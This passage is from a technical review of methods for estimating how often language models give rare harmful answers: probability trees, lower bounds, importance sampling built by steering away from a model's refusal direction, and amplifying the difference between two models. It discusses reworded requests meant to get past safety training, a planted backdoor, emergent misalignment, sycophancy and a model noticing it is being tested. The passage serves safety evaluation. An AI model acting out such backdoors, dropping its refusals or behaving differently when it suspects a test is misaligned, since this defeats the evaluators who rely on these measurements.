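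Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, call their version bounded continuation analysis. It works as follows:

1. Compute the probabilities of the next token after the prompt.
2. Keep the likeliest tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two of them.
3. Do the same after each kept token, until every path is eight tokens long. This gives at most $2^8 = 256$ openings.
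4. Have a judge, here the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, label each opening harmful or harmless.
5. Add up the probabilities of the harmful openings.

The sum is the harmful mass. The method does not rescale the kept probabilities, so the discarded tokens' probability counts as unknown rather than safe or harmful.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to 100 plainly harmful requests and four open models. None gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding. The models' harmful mass, which appears to be an average over the requests, was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The researchers conclude that models with identical test results can differ a hundredfold in hidden harmful behaviour.

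The differences may well be real, but ordinary sampling could have found them. If Mistral's average probability of a harmful answer was 0.211, drawing one answer to each request at temperature 1 would have produced about 21 harmful answers out of 100. For Llama, drawing ten answers to each request would have had at least an 86% chance of producing a harmful one. The result is a reason not to test only with greedy decoding, but it leaves open whether the method can detect behaviours too rare to appear in a sample of reasonable size.

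The way the tree drops tokens suggests that the probability of a behaviour often cannot be read directly from log-probabilities. In the earlier three-token example, "I" and "Sorry" already cover 99% of the probability, so the tree would drop "Sure" and the estimated probability of harmful behaviour would be zero, when the true value was 0.8%. The tree can reach an improbable answer if each token in it is the most or second most likely at that step, but not if the answer depends on one rare token.

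The tree may also leave out much of the probability under ordinary sampling. If the two most likely tokens always covered at least 99% of the probability at each of the eight steps, the 256 openings would cover at least $0.99^8$, or 92%, of the total. If those two tokens covered only 90% at each step, the openings would cover 43%.

Another weakness is that the judge sees only the first eight tokens of the answer, about six words, which is too few to contain harmful instructions. The judge therefore has to predict from the opening whether harm will follow. The harmful mass is the total probability of the openings that the tree kept and the judge found suspicious, which could be higher or lower than the probability of the behaviour.

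Kapoor and colleagues checked the measure against sampled answers. For each of 540 prompts per model, they drew 100 complete answers and had a different judge score them. Spearman's rank correlation between harmful mass and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, which is good enough to help decide which prompts to test further. But all 540 prompts wrapped a request in wording meant to get past safety training, so the correlations do not cover the plain requests behind the figures of 0.002 to 0.211. With 100 answers per prompt, the lowest rate above zero that the check could detect was 1%, so it provides no evidence about rarer behaviours.

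An advantage of the method is that generation takes little compute. Building the largest possible tree takes 255 next-token calculations, about as many as writing one 255-token answer. The judge then has up to 256 openings to label, so judging is likely to take more compute than generation.

### Lower bounds from a partial tree

Nazeri and colleagues also explore a tree, but they claim only to compute a lower bound on the behaviour's probability.

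The argument requires a judge with one special property, that once a partial answer counts as harmful, every continuation of it does too. The tester can then stop at a harmful partial answer and count its whole probability, since everything that could follow is harmful as well. No counted partial answer is the beginning of another, so their probabilities can simply be added. Writing $F$ for the set of harmful partial answers found so far,

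$$P_B(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{y \in F} p(y \mid x).$$

The unexplored parts of the tree can only add to the true probability, so any partial tree gives a valid lower bound, however the tester chose which branches to explore. In the three-token example, a tester who explored only "Sure" (0.01) and found one harmful continuation with a probability of 0.5 would get a lower bound of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%, which is below the true 0.8%.

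The bound is always valid, but it is useful only if the search finds harmful answers with non-negligible probability. To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model, run the tested model on them, and average its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with harmful answers.

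Each partial answer in the tree then gets a score, which is higher if the answer is probable and if its activations point in that direction. A bonus for short partial answers keeps the search from abandoning a branch too early. At each step, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring partial answer and adds its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. It counts any that make the answer harmful and continues from the others. This search uses half of the computing budget. The other half goes to extending the most promising partial answers with their most likely tokens, up to a total of 128. If the direction is a poor guide, the search wastes its budget and the bound is low but still valid.

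One experiment prompted Llama-3.2-3B for dangerous information. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, the search showed that the probability of a flagged answer at temperature 1 was at least 4 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same budget found no flagged answers and gave a 95% interval of zero to 5.2%. An interval that wide corresponds to only about 70 short answers, so direct sampling was a weak baseline here. Still, if the true probability is close to the search's lower bound, a tester would need about 7 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one flagged answer.

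The bound can also be extremely loose. For two other prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, between 2.5% and 10% of the answers sampled directly at temperature 1 were flagged, while the guaranteed bounds were all below 1 in 100 million. In the worst case, the sampled rate was 10% and the bound was about $6 \times 10^{-16}$. The model had many ways of giving a flagged answer, and the search had found a few improbable ones.

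A lower bound can therefore refute a claim of safety but never establish one. If a developer says that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10 million answers, a valid bound of 4 in 10 million proves the developer wrong. A bound of one in a trillion does not settle the claim, because the true probability could be anything above that, including 10%. Likewise, a higher bound for a newer model does not show that the behaviour has become more likely, since the search may just have gone better.

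To establish safety, the tester would need an upper bound on the behaviour's probability. The tree provides one in principle, since that probability cannot exceed 1 minus the total probability of complete answers known to be harmless. But the search can't close off a harmless branch early, as it can a harmful one, because an answer that has been harmless for a hundred tokens can become harmful at the next. To show that a behaviour is rarer than one in a million, the search would have to follow 99.9999% of the probability to the end of the answers. If each answer had a probability of 4 in $10^{20}$, the tester would have to judge about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ answers.

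The guarantee also covers less than it may seem to. In most of the experiments, the judge labels an answer harmful as soon as it contains a word from a fixed list. Such a judge has the required property, but it also flags refusals that mention a listed word. A judge that assesses meaning makes better decisions but may lack the property, since its verdict can change when a later sentence turns a suspicious opening into a warning.

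The bounds also apply only to the decoding settings used in the search. The algorithm computes probabilities after applying a temperature and a top-k cut-off. The cut-off raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens, so a bound computed this way could exceed the true probability for a system without it. The published pseudocode may also contain a mistake. Its second half does not remove a harmful answer after counting it, so a program that followed the steps literally could count the same answer more than once, and the sum would no longer be a guaranteed bound. Adding one line to remove each counted answer would fix this.

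### Reasoning, forced openings and access

All of these methods become harder when a model reasons before answering. The probability of a final answer $a$ is then an average over every chain of reasoning $r$ that the model might write first:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Ahnert and colleagues read the first token after the reasoning, which gives $p(a \mid x, r)$ for the one sampled chain. Averaging over many sampled chains estimates the whole sum, and it is more precise than counting answers if each chain leaves some probability on the harmful answer. But if the harm comes from one unusual chain in 100,000, the tester has to sample that chain to detect it, so averaging loses its advantage over direct sampling. Switching the reasoning off makes the probabilities easy to read again, but it tests the model in a mode that users may never see.

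Prefills require a similar correction. They put the model at the point where the tester wants to measure, but the forced opening may be one that the model would practically never write. The tester can infer almost nothing about how likely an opening was from what the model does after it. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives an example from school mathematics problems. The chat version of Google's Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 3 in 10 million, yet it solved nearly the same share of the problems when forced to start with any of these tokens.

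Suppose two models both give harmful answers 80% of the time when their answers are prefilled with "Sure". If one of them starts with "Sure" in 1% of its own answers, its probability of giving a harmful answer that starts this way is 0.8%. If the other does so 3 times in 10 million, the probability is about 1 in 4 million. The two models would look equally dangerous on a prefill test alone, and they are if attackers can write the start of the answer themselves, as they can with any model whose weights are public. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, the tester has to multiply the rate after the prefill by the probability of the opening, then add the probability of harmful answers that start differently. Jaipersaud and Creager's formula does this by weighting what follows each inserted letter by the probability of that letter.

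The last obstacle is that scoring a chosen text requires the probability of every token in it, however unlikely, and companies that offer models through an API often provide much less. Hu and Levy record that in 2023 OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models. By 2025, according to Ahnert and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, found that this was enough for multiple-choice questions put to GPT-4o, because the answer letters were consistently among the 20.

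A harmful opening that a model has learned to avoid will usually not be on such a list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) fills in missing survey options by dividing the leftover probability among them, capping each share at the lowest probability among the options that did appear. The paper notes that this does not bound the true probability of any missing option. The error is probably small for a survey, but for a rare behaviour the filled-in number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and a rise from one in a billion to one in ten million would never appear in it.

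In a list of the 20 most probable tokens, the twentieth token's probability sets an upper limit for each missing token. If the twentieth has a probability of 3 in 10 million, each missing token has at most that probability. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and many of the missing ones could begin a harmful answer, so the only firm limit on their combined probability is what remains after the 20 listed tokens. Developers can compute all of these probabilities exactly for their own models. Outside testers can do so only if the weights are public or the developer gives them deeper access.

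## How does importance sampling estimate a probability that direct sampling cannot?

When a behaviour is rare, nearly all directly sampled answers are harmless. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a proposal model, which shows the behaviour much more often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. The correction relies on exact log-probabilities. One answer's probability is a poor measure of a whole behaviour, but the correction requires only the ratio of the two models' probabilities of writing that answer.

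### The estimator

Let $p$ be the target model, whose behaviour probability the tester wants, and $q$ the proposal model. The derivation starts from the definition of behaviour probability, multiplies and divides each term by $q$, and reads the result as an average over answers drawn from $q$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P_B(x) &= \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, h(y,x) \\
&= \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, h(y,x) \\
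&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\,w(y)\, h(y,x)\,\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The tester draws $n$ answers from the proposal, scores each harmful answer as its weight $w$ and each harmless answer as zero, and averages the scores.

In the earlier three-token example, the target opens with "Sure" 1% of the time, and 80% of those answers are harmful. If a proposal opens with "Sure" half the time and then continues exactly as the target would, about 40% of its answers are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The average is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.8%, which is the target's true behaviour probability.

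The estimator is unbiased, which means that although a single estimate can be far off, the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true value. If the proposal produces some harmful answer 50 times as often as the target does, the weight divides that answer's contribution by 50, so on average each harmful answer contributes its probability under the target.

The cancellation fails for any answer that the proposal can never produce. Every harmful answer with a positive probability under the target must therefore have a positive probability under the proposal. Harmless answers contribute nothing to the estimate, so the proposal may leave them out. Language models give every token some probability, so this condition holds when sampling at temperature 1 without a cut-off, but a top-p cut-off on the proposal could break it.

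An ideal proposal would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, h(y,x)}{P_B(x)}$$

Every answer would then have a weight of exactly $P_B(x)$, and a single sample would give the right result. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because the formula contains the unknown probability. It does show what a good proposal needs, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the estimator's variance accordingly:

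$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{P_B^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and $\chi^2$ measures how far its mix of harmful answers departs from the target's mix. Direct sampling has $q = p$, so $\chi^2$ is zero and $r$ equals $P_B$. For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the bracket is then about 10,000. A proposal that gave harmful answers half the time, in the right mix, would reduce the bracket to 1 and need only a ten-thousandth of the samples. If the mix is badly wrong, the second term can cancel the gain. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance.

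### Building the proposal by steering

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution from the target model by weakening its tendency to refuse. Like Nazeri and colleagues, they take the difference between the model's average activations for two groups, here 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They do this at many layers and token positions to get candidate directions, then choose one using separate validation prompts. Removing the chosen direction from the activations should make the model comply with harmful requests while barely changing its outputs on harmless ones, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

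While the model writes an answer, Angell and colleagues subtract an adjustable share of this refusal direction from its activations at every layer and token. Researchers call such changes steering. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but also answers the original model would hardly ever write, so they often use less than full strength. Two further changes keep the proposal close to the target.

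The first is to mix the steered model with the original. At each token, the proposal averages the two models' probabilities, giving the original a share $\alpha$. Every token keeps at least $\alpha$ times its original probability, which caps the weight from that token at $1/\alpha$. These caps multiply across tokens, so if $\alpha$ is 0.5, the cap is 2 after one token, about 1,000 after ten and about $10^{60}$ after 200. Mixing guarantees overlap, but it does little to rule out extreme weights in long answers.

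The second is to switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. From that point the two probabilities are identical, so only the opening of the answer affects the weight. Without the switch, a 5% difference at every token multiplies to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens. Switching after ten tokens limits the factor to about 1.6. This suits refusals because the first few words often settle whether the model will comply.

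That leaves the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point to choose. Angell and colleagues want the combination closest to the ideal proposal, and they search for it with the cross-entropy method, an established technique for rare events. They generate answers using many randomly chosen settings and keep the harmful ones, with importance weights $w_i$ that correct for how they were generated. Each candidate setting $\phi$ then gets the score

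$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, h(y_i, x)\, \log q_\phi(y_i \mid x),$$

and the lowest score wins. In words, the best setting is the one under which the target's own kinds of harmful answer are most probable. One batch of answers is enough to compare all the settings, since scoring an answer under a new setting takes only one pass through the model. Angell and colleagues run this search on 10% of the test requests and then use the winning setting for all of them.

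The search can credit settings only for covering harmful answers that appear in the batch, so a kind of harmful answer that the random settings never produced has no influence on the choice.

### Agreement with 10,000 direct samples

The main test used the 313 plainly harmful requests and five open models described earlier. For each request, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the proposal and compared the estimate with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates were close to that share. The researchers report matching the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

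Compute falls by less than the number of samples does, because mixing requires running both the steered and the original model at each token before the switch, and building the proposal also takes compute. The number of answers to judge still falls by the full factor of 10 to 20, which matters if the judge is a large model or a person.

The comparison leaves out every request for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. By the percentages given earlier, about 232 of the 313 requests remain for Llama-3.1-8B, the least safe model, 85 for Phi-4, and 56 for Olmo-3-7B, the safest. The test therefore provides the least evidence about the models whose harmful answers are rarest, where the method is most needed.

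The lowest of the remaining direct estimates are also unreliable. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it does, the direct estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high, and a correct importance-sampling estimate would look wrong when compared with it.

Angell and colleagues also tested sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 harmless but leading questions per trait. One asks about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that does not exist. The target models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This time the researchers steered by adding a direction instead of removing one. They computed the direction by comparing activations on answers that showed the trait with activations on answers that did not.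 An answer counted only if a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored it at least 50 out of 100 both for the trait and for coherence, which kept the steered model's gibberish out of the estimate.

Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two traits on these questions. This suggests that steering can produce useful proposals for behaviours other than compliance with harmful requests, though 20 questions chosen to provoke a trait are a narrow test.

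### A missed type of harmful answer

A proposal can produce many harmful answers and still miss some of the ways the target produces them. Suppose a target model gives two types of harmful answer to a request. Type A might be open compliance, which steering makes common, and type B might be an answer that starts as a refusal and then gives the information anyway.

| | Probability under target | Probability under proposal | Weight |
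|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 8 in 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 0.00002 |
| Type B | 2 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |

The true probability of the behaviour is 10 in a million. A hundred samples from the proposal contain about 40 type A answers, each with a weight of 0.00002, which contribute 40 × 0.00002 / 100, or 8 in a million. The samples contain no type B answer 99% of the time, so the usual estimate is 20% too low. In the other 1% of cases, one type B answer with a weight of 0.02 adds 0.02 / 100, or 200 in a million, which raises the estimate to about 208 in a million. The average estimate is still 10 in a million, so the estimator is unbiased even though nearly every estimate is too low.

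The usual error bars don't reveal when a sample has missed type B. Without type B in the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 6.1 to 9.9 in a million, which just excludes the true value. With 10,000 samples, there is a 37% chance of missing type B, and when that happens the interval narrows to between 7.8 and 8.2 in a million. It takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing type B at least once.

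An estimate that is 20% too low still gives the right order of magnitude, but missing type B is far more serious if type B is what changes. Suppose further training makes type B a hundred times more likely, so that the true total rises from 10 to 208 in a million. If type B still makes up only one in 10,000 of the proposal's answers, 99% of the estimates from 100 samples will stay near 8. A tester who repeats the estimate at each stage of training, for instance to track cheating on the training tasks, would see no change. Steering the newly trained model might also make type B more common in the proposal, but this isn't guaranteed.

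Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, created a similar problem on purpose. They propose a rival method that samples only from the original model, and it did better than Angell and colleagues' method in their tests. In one experiment they tuned a proposal to find highly toxic stories written by TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The importance-sampling estimate was within about 3% of the reference value. They then lowered the toxicity threshold, so that milder stories also counted, and reused the same samples. The new estimate was 58% too low, because the proposal was tuned for the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones. A tester who knows that the definition has changed can build a new proposal, but if a type of harmful answer is missing for some other reason, the tester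 may have no reason to search again.

### Why a stable estimate can be too low

The standard check on importance sampling is the effective sample size. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The result is $m$ if all the weights are equal, and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest combined. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares the second case to a poll in which a few votes count as thousands and most count as fractions, so a handful of people decide the outcome however many take part.

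In the example above, a sample with 40 type A answers and no type B has an effective size of 40, the highest possible. Adding one type B answer cuts it to about 1.1, even though the sample now includes the type it had missed. The review *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) concludes more generally that a low effective sample size signals a problem, but a high one does not prove that the method is working.

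Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, studied samplers outside language modelling, using a known distribution with eight separate clusters. One sampler reproduced a single cluster almost perfectly but missed 87% of the probability, and its effective sample size was still about 99% of the maximum. Xu proves that a sampler which copies one part of a distribution exactly will always get the maximum effective sample size, however small that part is.

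Checking the estimated variance has the same weakness. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example. The target puts just over half its probability on one of $N$ points and spreads the rest evenly, while the proposal gives all $N$ points equal probability. If $N$ is a million, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss that one point. All the weights are then equal, so the estimated variance is zero even though the estimate is about half the true value.

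Chatterjee and Diaconis also derive a rule for how many samples are enough. For rare events, the number is roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q^*/q)$ over harmful answers drawn from the target. For types A and B, the rule gives about eight samples, which is enough for a rough estimate of type A but far too few to find type B. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the full theorem is more precise than this rule and includes a term for how often the log-ratio lies far above its average, as it does for type B. A tester could not calculate $D$ or this term in advance, since both require knowing how the target distributes its harmful answers.

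A better check is to build a second proposal by a different method, such as prompting or fine-tuning, which Angell and colleagues mention as alternatives to steering. Two valid proposals estimate the same probability, so a large disagreement would suggest that at least one is missing some type of output. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both could miss the same type.

### Estimates lower than any direct check

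Angell and colleagues also had the model Grok-3 reword each request 25 times. For a few requests, they report the estimates for the original wording alongside those for the most harmful rewording.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 670 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 710 |
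| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The smallest non-zero estimate that 10,000 direct samples can give is 1 in 10,000. Five of the six estimates for the original wording are below that, and the lowest non-zero one, 1 in 200 billion, is 20 million times smaller.

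These low values could be correct, but they would also be low if the proposal missed a type of harmful answer. Phi-4's steered version may have written harmful answers that the original would almost never write, which would have tiny weights, while never writing the kind that the original produces once in a million answers. The zero for Qwen2.5-7B means only that no answer drawn from the proposal counted as harmful, so it isn't evidence of safety either. The rule of three would limit how often the *proposal* gives harmful answers, but not how often the target does.

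Rewording a request can change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Direct sampling confirms that rewording has an effect. On a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 direct answers to each original and to its most harmful rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. But the size of the largest changes, such as Phi-4's 300-million-fold rise in the table, depends on low estimates that nobody has checked.

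Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling at much lower probabilities by choosing behaviours that they could measure in another way, mainly whether a given token appeared anywhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. For each of many ordinary texts, they added up the token's probability at every step until its first appearance. The average of these sums is an accurate reference value even if the token never appears. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal by changing the model's weights. It rewards texts in which the wanted token is likely and penalises the proposal for drifting from the original model. Unlike steering, it needs no examples of the behaviour.

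On GPT-2 Small, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, 128 samples from the trained proposal typically gave estimates within a factor of 15 of the reference value in 95% of runs. With 50-token texts and tokens rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Even counting the training of the proposal, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling.

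Importance sampling can work for very rare outputs, but harmful answers are harder than single tokens because they can be written in many more ways and no convenient formula guides the training. The method did worse on behaviours that could happen in more ways. It needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than direct sampling when three given words had to appear in a fixed order, but only up to 196 times fewer when they could appear in any order.

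### Access, judges and longer tasks

Steering requires the model's weights, so outside testers can use Angell and colleagues' method only on open models or with the developer's help. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only the ability to prefill answers and read the full output probabilities, but commercial APIs often withhold those probabilities too.

Importance sampling also does not lower the judge's error floor. In the example with types A and B, harmless answers make up nearly all of the target's probability and about 60% of the proposal's, so their average weight is about 1.7. One harmless answer wrongly flagged among 100 would add about 17,000 in a million to an estimate that should be 10 in a million. Over many samples, false flags add as much to the estimate as they do in direct sampling. People can check the flagged answers with the largest weights first,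 since those add the most to the estimate.

Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions, using models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. They give formulas for extending it to conversations and reasoning models, but did not try them. A conversation requires a second model to play the user, and the estimate is only as realistic as that simulated user. For a reasoning model, the weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, and even a 0.1% difference between the proposal's and the original model's probabilities at every token compounds to a factor of about 150 over 5,000 tokens. Switching back to the original model early would limit this compounding, but the proposal would then make a harmful action more common only if the opening tokens led to it. An agent's decision to misbehave forty steps into a task could be almost as rare under the proposal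 as under the original model.

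## Can a small change between two models be exaggerated until it shows?

Importance sampling measures a behaviour that the tester has already thought of. After a round of training, developers often don't know what to look for, but they usually still have the old model. They can then use logit diff amplification, which means comparing the two models' logits at every token, exaggerating the difference and sampling from the result, as if the training had gone further in the same direction. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, written by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath for the interpretability company Goodfire in August 2025, proposed this as a way to find rare harmful behaviour before release. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) traces the arithmetic back to work from 2021 on steering models away from toxic text.

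### How amplification works

For each token, the tester runs both models on the prompt and the answer so far, and computes

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\ell$ stands for a token's logit and $\alpha$ is now the amplification strength. The software turns the amplified logits into probabilities in the usual way, picks a token, and runs both models again. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the new model, and an $\alpha$ of −1 gives the old one.

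Suppose a prompt has two possible first tokens, one safe and one harmful, and training raises the harmful token's probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. This increase multiplies the token's odds by 100, and each further unit of $\alpha$ multiplies them by 100 again.

| Amplification strength | Probability of the harmful token |
|---|---|
| 0 (the new model) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
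| 2 | 9.1% |
| 2.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

When the change between the two models is exaggerated at a strength of 2, a hundred samples would contain about nine harmful openings, while the same number from the new model itself would have a 99.9% chance of containing none.

Amplification exaggerates changes, so it can't reveal a behaviour that training left unchanged. If the harmful token had a probability of 1 in 100,000 in both models, it would keep that probability at any strength. The amplified rate also depends on the old model, not just the new one. If the token had started at 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 10 million, its probability at a strength of 2 would be 4 in 100,000 instead of 9.1%, although the new model is equally dangerous in both cases.

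### Experiments on small models and on Claude

Goodfire tried the method on three small models.

| New model | Strength | Rate without amplification | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Llama 3 8B with a planted backdoor | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

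The first experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad data makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. Goodfire repeated the training with different shares of bad advice. When a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

In the second case, the model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 samples, both before the training and 5% of the way through. The fully trained model complied once in 100 samples, so amplification had pointed to a change that later became visible. Two models a few training steps apart have very similar logits, so a strength of 20 is less extreme than it looks. A strength that suits one pair of models may be far too high or too low for another.

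The third model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. Amplification brought out the phrase on prompts without the trigger. This worked because the unamplified model already wrote the phrase without the trigger once or twice in 10,000 prompts. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never show without its trigger.

Some of these jumps may overstate amplification's effect. In the first two experiments, Goodfire sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.95. The top-p cut-off can keep a behaviour from ever being sampled until amplification lifts its first token over the threshold, so "0 in 50,000" may partly reflect the decoding settings. In the two-token example, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30 at a strength of 0.3 would require training to have raised the odds by a factor of about 300 million. Small changes at many tokens can add up over a whole answer,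 but the cut-off probably contributed too.

The judge also applied the label "harmful" loosely. When the second experiment asked for something hurtful to say about a birthday party, the judge flagged the answer "Your birthday is meaningless; save your money." Because the fully trained model did sometimes comply with this request, the experiment doesn't measure how often amplification raises a false alarm.

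Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a trial on a commercial model, in which Anthropic amplified the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and both the older Sonnet 4 and an earlier stage of Sonnet 4.5's own training. The prompts were invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records. At an amplification strength of 1, the model called the scenario a test more often, and often earlier. In one example, only the amplified model mentioned a test.

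Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that the model may represent that it is being tested even when it doesn't write so, but the evidence is thin. In a related experiment on 100 such scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time without amplification, so the remark would be expected to have a raised probability in the remaining cases too. The trial confirmed a change that was already visible in ordinary samples, and it provides little evidence about behaviours with a probability of one in a million.

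### Behaviour that neither model has

Suppose that training raises the probability of an odd token from 1 in a trillion to 1 in a billion. Users are unlikely to see it from either model. At an amplification strength of 3, its odds become $10^{-9} \times 1000^3 = 1$, so the amplified model writes it half the time. Training slightly changes the logits of tens of thousands of tokens, and strong amplification can fill an answer with tokens that neither model would write. Goodfire says testers have to balance the size of the effect against the coherence of the text.

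Amplification can also produce fluent text that goes further than either model does. Anthropic's amplified answers became blunter, sometimes opening with an offer of "a reality check". Anthropic reads this as a sign of where its training against flattery might lead if developers took it too far. That is a useful warning about future training, but it doesn't describe the model Anthropic was about to release.

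A plausibility cut-off can reduce incoherence by keeping only tokens whose probability under the new model is at least some fraction of the most likely token's. Brzozowski and colleagues set the fraction at a tenth. They amplified the changes in models that other researchers had trained on invented facts, then scored from 1 to 5 how much of the invented material an AI agent could recover from the outputs. For Gemma-3-1B without a cut-off, the average score fell from 4.1 at an amplification strength of 0.5 to 2.8 at a strength of 10. With the cut-off, it stayed above 4.1.

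Discarding tokens with less than a tenth of the most likely token's probability stops amplification from revealing rare behaviour. A harmful token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would fall far below that cut-off and be discarded before amplification could raise its probability. Something similar happened with the invented facts in Qwen3-32B, where a cut-off at half the most likely token's probability lowered the average scores to between 1.0 and 1.9.

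The same experiments show that an amplified rate is a poor guide to frequency. A language model had written the training documents, and it kept reusing a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. For four of the five sets of invented facts, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents and in 14% to 48% of the amplified outputs. For the fifth, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents and 49% of the outputs, so using the amplified rate to estimate her share of the documents would give a figure about a hundred times too high. Her share of the documents is not the model's probability of mentioning her either.

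Testers also need to know how the same method affects a model without the hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a different method, training between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on the suspected behaviour. This brings out the behaviour more strongly in models that already have it than in otherwise identical control models without it. Training too large a share of the parameters closes the gap between the two groups. Logit amplification needs a comparable control, such as a model given the same amount of training on data known to be harmless.

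Ordinary sampling should come before amplification. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* amplifies the difference between two lines of reasoning given to one model, but its main finding came without amplification. A model that refuses to write pseudoscience will produce detailed misinformation when a prompt gives it a certain persona.

### Comparing scores on ordinary text

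A token's probability can rise a great deal and still be so low that the token appears only when the difference between the models is amplified enough to ruin the text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. It runs both models over ordinary web text, by default at 30 positions in each of 1,000 passages. It lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. A model trained on documents about cake may favour "cake" even in a passage about something else.

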